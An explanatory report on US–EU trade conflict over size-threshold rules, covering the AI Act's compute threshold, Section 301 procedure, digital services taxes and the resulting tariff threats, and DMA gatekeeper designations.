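# Trade conflict over AI safety rules that fall mainly on foreign firms

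## Size thresholds, unequal burdens and Section 301

Many laws for digital companies apply only to firms above a size threshold, measured by annual revenue, users, market value or computing power, for example. Most of the world's largest digital companies are American, so when a European or Asian government sets such a threshold, the firms above it tend to be foreign. The US government has repeatedly called these laws discriminatory and responded with trade investigations and tariff threats.

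The EU has applied this design to artificial intelligence. Among model developers, its 2024 AI Act puts the heaviest duties on those that make general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. Few companies train at that scale, and most that do are headquartered in the United States or China. Whether AI safety rules will draw the same response as digital taxes and platform rules depends partly on how a threshold that doesn't mention nationality comes to divide firms by nationality, and on what US trade law lets the government do about it.

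### Why lawmakers draw a line by size

The usual argument for a threshold is that larger platforms and models pose more risk. A platform with 100 million users that changes how it ranks sellers affects far more people than one with 10,000, and an AI model trained with a huge amount of computation can probably do more, including more harm, than a small one. Thresholds also protect small firms from compliance costs, much of which are fixed. An audit that costs €2 million takes 0.02% of the revenue of a firm that earns €10 billion and 20% of the revenue of a firm that earns €10 million. If the law covered both, the small firm might close, while the large one would barely be affected.

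Size thresholds also make supervision easier, since a regulator with a few dozen specialists can get to know seven companies well but not seven thousand. Using a number avoids disputes about which firms are covered. Under ordinary EU competition law, officials have to prove that a firm dominates its market before they can restrict its conduct. The Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU law that sets conduct rules for the largest platforms, or "gatekeepers", doesn't require that proof. Broadbent, Balbontin and colleagues (2026) criticize this in *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that opposes the DMA. By their account, the European Commission had come to think, after a decade of antitrust cases, that acting after the fact was too slow. Rules that bind firms in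 advance need a quick way to determine which firms they cover, and size is the obvious one.

Size thresholds use a firm's size as a proxy for the risk it poses. Revenue doesn't measure harm, and a firm just under the threshold may be as risky as one just over it. That defect is tolerable if the aim is a workable rule, but nobody can derive the exact threshold from the risk, so other motives can always influence the choice.

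### How a neutral number selects foreign firms

In a hypothetical country, ten firms sell online advertising, five of them domestic and five foreign. The foreign firms have annual worldwide revenues of €60 billion, €30 billion, €12 billion, €8 billion and €0.4 billion. The domestic firms have €6 billion, €2 billion, €1.5 billion, €0.5 billion and €0.3 billion. Parliament passes a law that imposes duties on every firm with revenue above €5 billion and doesn't mention nationality. Four of the five firms above the threshold are foreign, compared with one of the five below it.

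| Revenue cut-off | Foreign firms above | Foreign firms below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 10 (50%) | – |
| €1 billion | 4 of 7 (57%) | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| €5 billion | 4 of 5 (80%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| €7 billion | 4 of 4 (100%) | 1 of 6 (17%) |

This imbalance can arise without any intent to discriminate. Firms usually grow large at home before they sell abroad, so most foreign firms in a given market are already large, while the domestic firms include all the small ones that never expanded abroad. Counting worldwide revenue widens the gap, and the gap is wider still in a country with a small home market. If the cost of the law rises with revenue, the burden is even more uneven than the number of firms suggests, because foreign firms account for €110 billion of the €116 billion in revenue above the €5 billion line, or about 95%.

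The last two rows show how the choice of threshold can cause suspicion. Raising the cut-off from €5 billion to €7 billion exempts only one more firm, the largest domestic one. An outsider reading the law can't tell whether parliament chose €7 billion to protect that firm or because it thought serious risk began there. Lowering the cut-off to €1 billion makes the foreign share much smaller, but only by covering two more domestic firms, which the threshold was partly meant to spare. Thresholds in real proposals vary too. Some laws modelled on the DMA have no high revenue threshold, and Broadbent and colleagues expect that these may cover several smaller domestic firms. By contrast, five of the seven companies that the EU has named as gatekeepers are American.

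Trade lawyers call discrimination de jure when it is written into a rule's text, as in a tax on "foreign suppliers", and de facto when a rule that does not mention nationality has an unequal effect on foreign firms. Both can violate national treatment, the duty in trade agreements to treat foreign goods, services or suppliers no worse than like domestic ones.

Most of the dispute over thresholds is about which firms count as "like". Suppose a law covers only firms that earn more than €5 billion. A foreign firm that earns €8 billion and a domestic firm that earns €6 billion are both covered, so neither has a complaint. But if the foreign firm competes for the same advertisers as a domestic firm that earns €2 billion, only the foreign firm pays to comply. Defenders of the law argue that the two firms aren't alike because firms of different sizes pose different risks. Critics argue that firms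 selling the same thing to the same customers are alike whatever their size. World Trade Organization (WTO) panels have built up case law on this question but haven't settled it.

Almost any size threshold will produce an 80% foreign share among the firms covered if a country's own firms are small, so the figure alone is weak evidence of protectionism. A change to the threshold during drafting that exempted a domestic firm would be much stronger evidence.

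### Section 301, step by step

Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 allows the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) to investigate a foreign government's practices and retaliate on its own findings, without waiting for an international panel to decide such questions. The law explicitly covers digital matters. Its text, in the U.S. Code's *Enforcement of United States Rights Under Trade Agreements* (2024), defines "commerce" to include American investment abroad and services such as "transfers of information".

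Any interested person, such as a company or trade association, can file a petition, and USTR then has 45 days to open an investigation or publish its reasons for declining. USTR can also open a case itself after consulting its advisory committees. Congress set no criteria for accepting a petition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974* (2026), a short guide for members of Congress.

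USTR must ask the foreign government for consultations on the day the investigation opens, though in a petition case it can delay the request for up to 90 days to check or strengthen the petition. If the case involves a trade agreement and consultations fail, USTR must use that agreement's dispute procedure after 150 days at the latest. Many cases about digital rules need not involve an agreement.

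USTR must then give the public at least 30 days' notice to comment and hold a hearing if any interested person asks for one. If it decides that the matter is urgent, it can take comments after the decision instead. The interagency Section 301 Committee runs the hearings and makes recommendations. USTR's questions to the public are fairly open. In an investigation into factory overcapacity that began in March 2026, it asked whether the practices were unreasonable or discriminatory, how heavily they burdened US commerce, and what action to take, with or without tariffs, according to a summary of the notice by the law firm Thompson Hine (2026).

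USTR then makes its determination. It has to find that the practice "burdens or restricts" US commerce, and also that the practice meets at least one of these descriptions:

- "Unjustifiable": the practice violates the international legal rights of the United States. USTR must then act, with a few exceptions, and it must also act when a practice breaches a trade agreement.
- "Unreasonable": the practice is "otherwise unfair and inequitable", whether or not it violates any legal right. USTR acts if it judges action appropriate.
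- "Discriminatory": the definition includes, "when appropriate", any denial of national treatment, or of most-favoured-nation treatment (treatment no worse than other foreign countries get). Here too USTR acts if it judges action appropriate.

Section 301 lists denial of national treatment as both "unjustifiable" and "discriminatory". The difference seems to be whether the United States has a legal right to national treatment in the case at hand. If it does, USTR must retaliate; otherwise, USTR can still call the rule discriminatory and choose to retaliate.

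USTR therefore does not need to find a breach of a trade agreement. Under the "unreasonable" test, it can also find a size threshold unfair without deciding whether the threshold amounts to de facto discrimination, so the question about "like" firms, which could decide a WTO case, may not come up. Congress did give officials one factor to weigh when they judge unreasonableness, which is the opportunities foreign firms have in the United States. Broadbent and colleagues make a similar comparison when they argue that European technology companies operate freely in America while American ones do not in Europe. The burden test is also undemanding. Citing the Congressional Research Service, they note that USTR need not show the "material injury" that some other US trade laws require.

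If the finding goes against the foreign country, USTR chooses a remedy. It can put duties or other restrictions on the country's goods, charge fees on or restrict its services, limit the licences of its service suppliers, suspend trade concessions, or sign an agreement in which the country drops the practice or pays compensation. Where it restricts imports, it must prefer duties to other measures. It can target any goods or economic sector, "without regard to whether or not" they had anything to do with the practice. This may be the statute's most important clause for digital disputes, because services such as search engines don't pass through customs. USTR can instead put duties on goods such as cars and handbags, whose makers can lobby the government that wrote the digital rule. Broadbent and colleagues include tariffs on goods outside technology among the possible threats against the DMA,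 and append a list of luxury goods and vehicles.

Section 301 limits the size of retaliation only when retaliation is mandatory, in which case it must match the value of the burden on US commerce. For practices that are merely unreasonable or discriminatory, the statute calls for "appropriate and feasible" action and gives no formula for its size.

Section 301 gives USTR generous deadlines. It has 12 months from opening a case to make its determination, or up to 18 months if a trade agreement is involved. It then has 30 days to act, and can usually delay by up to 180 more days if it sees progress in talks or thinks a delay is desirable. Retaliation lapses after four years unless someone who benefits from it asks in the last 60 days for it to continue. This condition is easy to meet, and the tariffs that the first Trump administration put on Chinese goods in 2018 are still in force.

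### Why Section 301 became the main US tariff tool in 2026

Through 2025 President Trump's broadest tariffs rested on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). He declared the US trade deficit a national emergency and taxed nearly all imports at 10% or more. On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six Supreme Court justices held that IEEPA authorises no tariffs. The Act gives the president power to "regulate" importation, and Chief Justice Roberts wrote that regulating does not include taxing. He also wrote that when Congress does hand over tariff powers, it does so clearly and with careful constraints. Section 301 fits that description because it explicitly provides for duties and prescribes a procedure. Justice Kavanaugh, dissenting, expected other statutes to justify most of the same tariffs with "a few additional procedural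 steps" (quoted by SCOTUSblog).

As a stopgap while the administration took those steps, Trump used Section 122 of the same 1974 Act, which allows temporary tariffs, to put 10% on nearly all imports from 24 February. Mondaq's *USTR Launches Awaited Section 301 Investigations of 16 Economies for Manufacturing Overcapacity* explains that Section 122 tariffs can't exceed 15%, or last more than 150 days unless Congress extends them, while Section 301 tariffs have neither limit. In May the US Court of International Trade ruled by two votes to one that even the stopgap exceeded the president's authority, according to Almazora (2026) in *New Section 301 tariffs target China, EU and 12 other trade partners*.

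By then the replacement was well under way. On 12 March USTR opened cases against 60 economies for failing to ban imports made with forced labour. It held hearings in April, found the failure "unreasonable" on 2 June, took comments on its proposed tariffs, held more hearings in July and announced its final action on 23 July (USTR, 2026). Duties of 10% or 12.5% began the next day, when the stopgap expired. They apply to partners that supply 99.4% of US imports, according to a USTR figure cited in EY's *USTR takes final action imposing tariffs on 60 trading partners* (2026).

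Economies that already had a forced-labour import ban, or had promised one in a trade deal with Washington, generally paid 10%, and most others paid 12.5%. Doing what USTR asked lowered the rate by only 2.5 percentage points, which looks more like a general tariff than a penalty for a specific practice. Lawyers had read the investigations this way from the start. Townsend, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Opportunity to Comment on Foreign Trade Practices with New Tariffs Looming*, told clients in March that the new tariffs were meant to replace the ones the Supreme Court had struck down. In 2026 a country could face Section 301 tariffs without having any digital or AI rules, so the tariffs alone are little evidence that such rules cause trade conflict.

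USTR followed the same procedure in the overcapacity cases. On 25 November USTR (2026) found the practices of 14 economies, including the EU, "unreasonable". Almazora reports that the resulting duties could start in January 2027, after public comments and a hearing.

A Section 301 case that USTR opened against Brazil in 2025 covered digital trade and electronic payments alongside ethanol and other complaints, and in mid-July 2026 Trump announced 25% tariffs on some Brazilian imports, according to Wiseman (2026), in *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall*. Because the case combined so many complaints, it is hard to say how much of the 25% was about digital policy. The Congressional Research Service had noted in March that the administration might take up digital regulations next, including digital services taxes. USTR first investigated such a tax in 2019, in France,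 and found it discriminatory.

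## Digital services taxes and the first tariff threats

A digital services tax (DST) takes a percentage of the revenue, not the profit, that large digital companies earn in a country. Tax treaties generally let a country tax a foreign company's profits only if the company has a physical base there, such as an office. Governments adopted DSTs because a social network can sell plenty of advertising in a country without such a base. In March 2018 the European Commission proposed a 3% tax for the whole EU. EU tax laws need every member state's consent, and several states objected, including Ireland, Sweden and Denmark, so France passed its own version. The National Assembly approved it by 88 votes to 7 in its first vote, and President Emmanuel Macron signed it in July 2019.

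### How the French tax works

France charges a 3% tax on revenue from platforms that connect users, such as online marketplaces and dating sites, and from advertising targeted with users' data. A corporate group pays only if its revenue from these services in the previous year exceeded €750 million worldwide and €25 million in France.

Companies calculate their taxable revenue by multiplying worldwide revenue from the service by the share of its transactions, advertisements or accounts that involve a user in France, rather than by adding up their actual French sales. USTR's *Report on France’s Digital Services Tax* (2019) gives an example. A marketplace handles 10 million transactions a year and earns $10 on each. Users in France take part in 750,000 of them, or 7.5%, so the taxable amount is $7.5 million and the 3% tax is $225,000. If the marketplace earns only $8 on each of those transactions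 because users in France buy cheaper things, its actual French revenue is $6 million. As long as worldwide revenue stays at $100 million, the formula still gives $7.5 million, so the company pays 3.75% of what it earned in France.

A tax on revenue also takes a larger share of profit from companies with thin margins. For a company that keeps 10% of its revenue as profit, a 3% tax takes 30% of that profit. At a 30% margin it takes 10%, and a company that makes a loss still has to pay. Companies that owe French corporate income tax can deduct the DST as an expense, and at the 2019 rate this deduction recovered about a third of the DST.

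Nobody had an official list of the companies above the thresholds, so USTR relied on a study by Deloitte and on statements by French parliamentarians. It counted 27 corporate groups. Seventeen were American, two were German, two were Japanese, and China, Spain, the Netherlands, Norway, the UK and France had one each. The French group was Criteo, an advertising technology firm. It was one of nine groups that would pay the tax on advertising, and the other eight were American.

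### Why USTR called it discriminatory

USTR had better evidence than the 26-to-1 split between foreign and French groups, which proves little by itself. The Commission's 2018 proposal also used a €750 million worldwide threshold, but it counted all of a group's revenue, while France counted only revenue from the taxed services. The supermarket chain Carrefour had revenue of €77.9 billion in 2018 and the advertising group Publicis €9.95 billion, so both would have exceeded the Commission's worldwide threshold. Both sell the kinds of services France taxed, but only as a small part of their business, and USTR did not expect either to pay the French tax. According to USTR, France never publicly explained the change.

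The change may have been innocent, since a tax on certain services might reasonably count only revenue from those services, and the French test would also spare a foreign supermarket chain with a small online marketplace. But it exempted two of the country's largest companies. The Commission seems to have known that such choices could look discriminatory. USTR cites two European tax scholars, Johannes Becker and Joachim Englisch, who wrote that officials had considered higher thresholds that would have exempted every European firm but dropped them because the discrimination would have been too obvious.

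USTR made a similar complaint about which services France chose. The tax applied to the fees a marketplace earned from other sellers, but not to a shop's online sales of its own stock. Seven of the top online retailers in France were French, and they mostly owned their stock, whereas eBay owned none and most of Amazon's sales came from outside sellers. The tax covered rides booked through Uber but not those booked through a French taxi company's app. The law also exempted platforms that mainly supply digital content, which spared the music services Deezer, from France, and Spotify, from Sweden. It apparently did not treat apps as content, so it covered Apple's and Google's app stores.

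Bruno Le Maire, the finance minister, and many colleagues called the measure the "GAFA tax", after Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon, and a government website used the name in a headline. Mounir Mahjoubi, the minister for digital affairs, wrote that France "will not be a digital colony". Le Maire said the thresholds were meant to avoid slowing down French start-ups, a reason any government might give for a size threshold. Jean-Noël Barrot, a member of the National Assembly, went further and said the tax would give French start-ups "a comparative advantage" over large platforms that were often foreign. When Amazon said it would pass the cost on to its sellers, an aide to Le Maire welcomed the prospect that the company would become less competitive.

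All this is decent evidence that French lawmakers wanted to spare French firms, but weaker evidence that they wanted to target American ones specifically, since six of the 27 groups came from other European countries. The evidence also came almost entirely from one side. All ten witnesses at USTR's hearing, including representatives of Google, Amazon and Facebook, supported the investigation.

USTR also objected that the law was signed in July but taxed revenue from 1 January. It objected to a tax on revenue when more than 3,000 tax treaties are built on taxing income, to the law's reach over companies with no base in France, and to its focus on a small group of digital firms. Because these objections did not depend on the firms' nationality, they could support a finding that the tax was "unreasonable" even without discrimination.

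### France's defence

Le Maire argued that the digital giants were undertaxed, often citing a figure from the Commission's impact assessment that put their tax rate 14 percentage points below that of other companies. USTR replied that the firm whose study the Commission had used had publicly rejected that interpretation, and that other studies found digital companies paid about as much as others, or more.

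USTR seems to be right about the average tax rate, but a worldwide average doesn't show where a company pays. A company could pay 20% of its profits in tax, nearly all of it to the United States and Ireland, and France could still object that it received very little from a business with millions of French users. French officials also argued that these users create value by supplying data. USTR answered that carmakers and hospitals also profit from users' data, and quoted the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that hosts international tax talks, on how hard it is to separate the digital economy from the rest. That is a fair criticism of a tax on digital firms alone, but it doesn't settle which country should tax the profits.

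Le Maire also promised that France would withdraw the tax once the OECD talks produced a global deal. USTR pointed out that parliament had amended the bill several times without adding a clause to end the tax. France was still collecting it in 2026.

### Tariffs that nobody paid

In December 2019 USTR proposed duties of up to 100% on 63 categories of French goods, worth about $2.4 billion a year, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2019). Le Maire expected the tax to raise about €500 million a year from all the companies it covered, so the proposed duties could have cost French exporters several times as much as the tax cost American firms. In January 2020 Macron and Trump agreed to a pause, in which France put off collecting that year's instalments until the end of the year and the United States held back its tariffs.

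USTR's *Notice of Action in the Section 301 Investigation* (2020), published in July, shortened the list, dropping champagne and cheese. The duty was now 25%, on cosmetics, soap and handbags worth about $1.3 billion a year. If trade had stayed the same, it would have raised about $325 million a year, much closer to what American companies owed France. USTR suspended the duties for up to 180 days. France resumed collecting its tax in late 2020, and in January 2021 USTR extended the suspension indefinitely.

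By then it had opened cases against ten more jurisdictions that had adopted or were considering such taxes: Austria, Brazil, the Czech Republic, the EU, India, Indonesia, Italy, Spain, Turkey and the UK. In 2021 it dropped the cases against Brazil, the Czech Republic, the EU and Indonesia because they had not adopted a tax, and found against the six countries that had. The Biden administration continued the cases and in June 2021 announced 25% duties on about $2.1 billion of goods from the six, but suspended them the same day to leave time for the OECD talks.

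In October 2021 more than 130 governments agreed on the outline of a two-part tax reform. Pillar One, the part that concerned digital companies, would let countries tax some of the profits of very large groups according to where their customers are. It would apply to groups with revenue above €20 billion and a profit margin above 10%, and would divide the right to tax a quarter of the profit above that margin among the countries where their customers are. For a group with revenue of €40 billion and profit of €10 billion, €6 billion is above the 10% margin, so those countries would divide the right to tax €1.5 billion.

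Two weeks later Austria, France, Italy, Spain and the UK reached an agreement with the United States. They could keep their taxes until Pillar One took effect. If a company paid more under a national tax in the meantime than it would have owed under Pillar One, it could later credit the difference against its Pillar One tax. In return the United States dropped the duties. Turkey and India soon made similar agreements.

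In the truce, the US government accepted Pillar One even though it also had a size threshold, far higher than France's, and many of the groups above it were American. The government apparently found this tolerable because Pillar One taxed profit, covered most industries and would have replaced the national taxes, and because the US had helped to write it.

But Pillar One needed a treaty, which the governments never finished, and the truce expired in June 2024. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump declared that the OECD deal had no force in the United States, and in February he told USTR to consider reopening the old cases.

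### Canada and India withdraw

In July 2023 most of the governments in the OECD talks agreed to hold off on new digital taxes for another year, but Canada refused. Its law, passed in 2024, imposed a 3% tax on Canadian digital revenue above C$20 million for groups with worldwide revenue of at least €750 million, and applied retroactively from 2022. Companies therefore owed three years of tax in a single payment, due on 30 June 2025. American companies owed about $2 billion of this, according to press reports.

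On 27 June Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax. On 29 June Canada announced that it would repeal the tax, and the talks resumed. This is the clearest case of a government giving up a digital tax under US trade pressure, and the United States achieved it without a Section 301 finding or a new tariff. Canada gained little from the repeal. On 1 August the United States raised its tariff on Canadian goods not covered by the North American trade agreement from 25% to 35%, mainly on the ground that Canada had not done enough about fentanyl.

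India's 2% "equalisation levy", introduced in 2020, was different because it applied only to foreign companies, making it a case of de jure discrimination. Its threshold was just ₹20 million (under $300,000) of Indian sales, so even fairly small foreign firms could owe it, while the largest Indian firms were exempt. India abolished it from August 2024, when no American tariff was pending, calling it ambiguous and burdensome to comply with. It then scrapped an older 6% levy on online advertising from 1 April 2025, during trade talks with Washington. The next day Trump announced a 26% tariff on Indian goods, and by the end of August the rate was 50%, half of it a penalty for buying Russian oil.

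With less publicity, New Zealand abandoned a DST bill in May 2025, and Pakistan withdrew a new 5% digital levy that July.

In May 2025 Trump struck a trade deal with Britain that left the British DST unchanged. In October the French National Assembly voted to double France's rate to 6%, but the rate was still 3% the following June. Italy broadened its tax in 2025 by dropping its domestic threshold of €5.5 million.

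### The threats of 2026

In April 2026 Trump turned to Britain, threatening to "impose a big tariff on the UK" unless it dropped its digital services tax, according to Lacey's *The UK tax that makes President Trump furious* (2026), written for the campaign group Tax Justice UK. That same week the British government announced that the tax had raised £944 million in the 2025–26 financial year, up 17% on the year before, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Tech Companies Pay £944 Million in UK Digital Services Taxes* (2026).

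On 15 June, just before the G7 summit in France, Trump threatened a 100% tariff on French wine and champagne unless France removed its digital services tax. These exports already faced a 15% tariff. Macron refused, and Xinhua's *Trump threatens 100 pct tariff on French wines, champagnes* (2026) quotes him as saying that the EU and the United States had only just settled their tariffs and now needed stability.

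Eleven days later Trump extended the threat to any country that imposed a digital services tax. In a post quoted in CBS News' *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax*, he wrote that such a country would "immediately be met with a 100% TARIFF" on all its goods, and that the tariff would override any trade agreement. The post mentioned European countries that were close to adopting a tax, and Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* interpreted it as a warning about new taxes. According to Stan (2026), in *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*, the post came one day after the EU ratified its trade deal with the United States, and the EU did not change its position.

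No law seems to have allowed such a tariff immediately. Neither emergency powers nor the 15% stopgap would have permitted it, and a 1930 law against countries that discriminate against American commerce caps tariffs at 50%. Section 301 requires an investigation first, although USTR could perhaps have revived its old finding against France. The Irish Times (2026) observed in an editorial that Trump had not followed through on many of his earlier threats. He also appears not to have carried out this one by early December. USTR's Section 301 findings in November concerned factory overcapacity.

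The threat still had an effect in London, where business groups warned that a dispute could cost manufacturers billions (Koopman, 2026, *UK firms ‘bracing for change’ as Trump revives tariff threat*). The government had decided in its November 2025 review to keep the tax until a global alternative existed (City AM, *Big Tech pays up as Reeves keeps digital tax*). It hoped Pillar One would take effect by 2027, three years later than first planned (Bloomberg Tax, 2025, *UK Studies Global Deal on Digital Taxes by 2027 Amid OECD Delays*). In August 2026, after the Trump administration said the 100% threat was "not a bluff", Britain signalled that it might reconsider the tax (Ventura, 2026, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*).

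But in September campaigners wrote to the prime minister and chancellor, asking them to keep the tax and extend it to AI companies. Tax Justice UK published the letter as *Don’t cave in to Trump on digital services tax* (2026). The new chancellor's Budget on 28 October raised taxes on banks and gambling. The accountancy firm BDO's summary, *How will the 2026 Budget affect your plans?* (2026), lists no change to the DST in its corporate tax section.

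| Country | Rate | Thresholds (worldwide; domestic) | Main US threats | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 3% | €750m; €25m | Up to 100% on $2.4bn of goods (2019); 25% on $1.3bn (2020); 100% on wine (2026) | Kept |
| UK | 2% | £500m; £25m | 25% on about $890m (2021); 100% on all goods (2026) | Kept, but under reconsideration in August |
| Italy | 3% | €750m; none since 2025 | 25% on about $390m (2021) | Kept and broadened |
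| Spain | 3% | €750m; €3m | 25% on about $320m (2021) | Kept |
| Austria | 5%, online advertising only | €750m; €25m | 25% on about $65m (2021) | Kept |
| India | 2%, foreign firms only | None; ₹20m | 25% on about $120m (2021) | Abolished in 2024 |
| Canada | 3% | €750m; C$20m | End of trade talks (2025) | Dropped before the first payment |

The June 2026 threat of 100% on all goods would in principle cover Italy, Spain and Austria as well.

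### Why some governments gave way

As an explanation, dependence on American trade fits Canada very well but India and New Zealand less well. Canada sends about three quarters of its goods exports to the United States, while the UK sends about a sixth and France, Italy, Spain and Austria each send roughly a tenth or less. But India sends just under a fifth, not much more than the UK, and New Zealand sends about an eighth, which is less than the UK. National averages also understate the pressure on particular industries. The United States took 21% of French wine and spirits exports in 2025, according to the South China Morning Post's *Trump threatens 100% tariff on French wines over digital tax* (2026). That is well over twice its share of all French exports, yet France held out.

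How long a tax has been in force seems to matter more. Canada, New Zealand and Pakistan all gave up taxes that were new or not yet law, while all five European countries in the table had been collecting theirs for years. Repealing an established tax forces the finance ministry to replace the revenue, and companies have already built the cost into their prices. A new tax has fewer defenders, and Canada's also had a large payment due on a known date, which gave Trump a deadline to use in pressing for repeal. India doesn't fit this pattern, because it gave up a levy it had collected for four years.

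The amount of money involved does little to explain why Canada gave up its digital services tax within two days. Canada's budget watchdog had expected the tax to raise C$7.2 billion over five years, or about C$1.4 billion (£800 million) a year, which is not much less than Britain collects from its own.

The 2021 truce protected the European taxes from tariffs for almost three years, and by then they were well established. Canada's tax began just as the truce ended. EU members also negotiate on trade as a bloc, so a dispute over France's tax puts the whole EU deal at risk, including for American exporters. In June 2025 Canada was negotiating alone, over tariffs that were already hurting it.

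Seven countries are too few to separate these explanations, especially because Canada had nearly every disadvantage. The table also leaves out governments that never proposed a tax because they feared the reaction. The European Commission may be one example. It considered an EU-wide digital levy in 2025 but left it out of the new revenue sources it proposed that July, in the last weeks of its tariff talks with Washington.

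Britain is the most informative of the unresolved cases. It is outside the EU and depends more on American trade than the other countries that kept their taxes, but it has collected its digital services tax since 2020 and now raises nearly £1 billion a year from it.

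## Gatekeeper designations and the dispute with Washington

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) has size thresholds much like those in France's digital services tax, but it requires companies above them to change their products. American officials were complaining about the DMA in 2021, while the European Parliament was still debating it. Since 2025 they have tied it to tariffs on European steel.

### Who counts as a gatekeeper

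The DMA covers ten kinds of "core platform service", among them search engines, social networks, online marketplaces, operating systems, browsers, messaging and cloud computing. A company is a gatekeeper if it has a lasting position as an important gateway between businesses and their customers. The Act presumes this when three conditions hold:

- The group had EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year.
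- It offers the same core platform service in at least three member states.
- In each of the last three years that service had at least 45 million monthly end users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, and at least 10,000 yearly business users.

The European Commission named six groups in September 2023 and Booking in May 2024.

| Group | Parent's home | Designated services |
|---|---|---|
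| Alphabet (Google) | US | 8, including Search, Android, Chrome, YouTube and Google Play |
| Meta | US | 5, including Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp |
| Apple | US | 4: App Store, Safari, iOS and iPadOS |
| Amazon | US | 2: marketplace and advertising |
| Microsoft | US | 2: Windows and LinkedIn |
| ByteDance | China | 1: TikTok |
| Booking | US, with its main business in Amsterdam | 1: Booking.com |

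Broadbent and colleagues follow the usual practice of counting five of the seven gatekeepers as American and treating Booking as European. Küsters (2026) counts six in *Making Enforcement Negotiable?*, a brief for an Italian think tank. Six seems more accurate, because the duties bind the whole group and Booking Holdings has its headquarters in Connecticut. By that count, no gatekeeper has a European parent.

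Gatekeepers have six months after designation to comply with a list of conduct rules. For example, they must let app developers tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere and let rivals' products work with their operating systems. They may not rank their own services above competitors' in search results or combine a person's data across services without consent. A company can't defend a breach by showing that its conduct did no harm. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeat offences.

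### How a company can contest designation

A company that reaches the thresholds has two months to notify the Commission, which then has 45 working days to designate it. In its notification, the company can argue that, exceptionally, its service isn't an important gateway despite the numbers, for example because it barely exceeds the user thresholds or because the service is a small part of its market. The Commission will not consider arguments about efficiency or how to define the market, which are the main defences in an ordinary competition case. If the company's arguments seriously call the presumption into question, the Commission can open a market investigation, which it aims to finish within five months.

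Several of these rebuttals have worked. In 2023 the Commission accepted the arguments for Gmail, Microsoft's Outlook.com and Samsung's browser, so Samsung is not a gatekeeper. In 2024 it declined to designate Apple's iMessage, Microsoft's Bing, Edge and advertising service, TikTok's advertising service, and the social network X and its advertising arm. Most of these services are American, which weakens the claim that the Commission uses the Act to catch as many American products as it can.

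ByteDance challenged its gatekeeper designation in court. Its EU turnover was below the €7.5 billion threshold, so it qualified only through its market value, which it argued came mostly from its business in China. The EU's General Court rejected the argument in July 2024, reasoning that a high worldwide value shows that a group has the resources to make money from its users in Europe.

The Commission can also designate a service that misses a threshold. It designated Apple's iPadOS this way in April 2024, when the system had slightly too few end users but about eleven times the required number of business users. In November 2025 it opened inquiries on the same basis into Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. This route gives officials more discretion than the thresholds do, so a government looking for bias would have more to examine here.

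### Did lawmakers draw the line around American firms?

The Commission's proposal of December 2020 set the financial thresholds at €6.5 billion of turnover and €65 billion of market value. Andreas Schwab, the German member who steered the bill through the European Parliament, proposed €10 billion and €100 billion in 2021, and wanted to cover only groups with at least two core platform services. Parliament settled on €8 billion and €80 billion. The final compromise with national governments, in March 2022, set the thresholds at €7.5 billion and €75 billion and required only one core platform service.

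Schwab told the Financial Times in 2021 that the law should concentrate on the five biggest companies, with China's Alibaba as a possible sixth, and should not go further down the list just to include a European company and please President Biden. Biden's National Security Council complained to the EU about the remark. Broadbent and colleagues treat Schwab's comment as evidence of intent and therefore call the DMA de jure discrimination. They concede that the text doesn't mention nationality, so in the more common usage they are alleging de facto discrimination, with evidence of motive.

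Schwab's draft is better evidence than the remark. ByteDance and Booking each have one designated service, so its two-service rule would probably have excluded both, leaving only the five American giants as gatekeepers. But lawmakers dropped that rule, and the final thresholds are closer to the Commission's proposal than to Schwab's. The exact figures also made no difference to those five, since even Meta, the smallest, was worth more than €200 billion at its lowest point in 2022.

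European companies that the changes spared are harder to find. Zalando, a German online fashion retailer, may be the closest example. Its annual revenue has exceeded €10 billion since 2021, most of it from the EU, and the Commission counts well over 45 million monthly users. Schwab's €10 billion threshold might have exempted it, but the final threshold probably doesn't. Zalando seems to escape designation because fewer than 10,000 businesses sell through it.

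Broadbent and colleagues name Spotify and the German software company SAP as European firms that may be dominant in their fields but are too small overall for the DMA. However, SAP is worth far more than the €75 billion market-value threshold, and Spotify was above it throughout 2025, so that threshold doesn't exempt them. Spotify is exempt mainly because the list of core platform services doesn't include music streaming, and it avoided France's digital services tax in much the same way. If European lawmakers did protect their own companies, they more likely did so through the choice of services than through the thresholds.

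Broadbent and colleagues argue more convincingly that a group's total revenue doesn't show whether it dominates any particular market. Some European firms have larger shares of national markets than the gatekeepers do. Britain's 2024 digital markets law requires the regulator to find "substantial and entrenched market power" before imposing duties. Such findings had been slow in the EU, where the Commission opened its case about Google's treatment of rival shopping services in 2010 and the last appeal ended in 2024.

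The Commission argues that the DMA regulates conduct, whoever engages in it. Its competition chief, Teresa Ribera, and Henna Virkkunen, who is responsible for technology, wrote to the US Congress that the rules apply to companies regardless of where they are located, according to Euronews. Officials also cite ByteDance and Booking as non-American gatekeepers, though Booking is a weak example because its parent is American. Companies can appeal to the EU courts, which sometimes side with them. In September 2024 the General Court annulled a €1.49 billion competition fine on Google.

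American competitors also gain from the rules. Epic Games has used them to distribute its games outside Apple's App Store, and the screens that let people choose a browser list Firefox and Brave, both from American developers. American judges have imposed similar duties. In April 2025, a week after the EU fined Apple for stopping developers from steering customers to cheaper offers, a federal judge in California found Apple in contempt of an order against much the same conduct.

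All this makes it more likely that the motive was to restrain a handful of giants that everyone knew were American than to protect European firms. Restraining them may still be de facto discrimination if smaller European rivals count as "like" firms. A WTO panel could decide this, but the United States hasn't brought a case, as Küsters notes.

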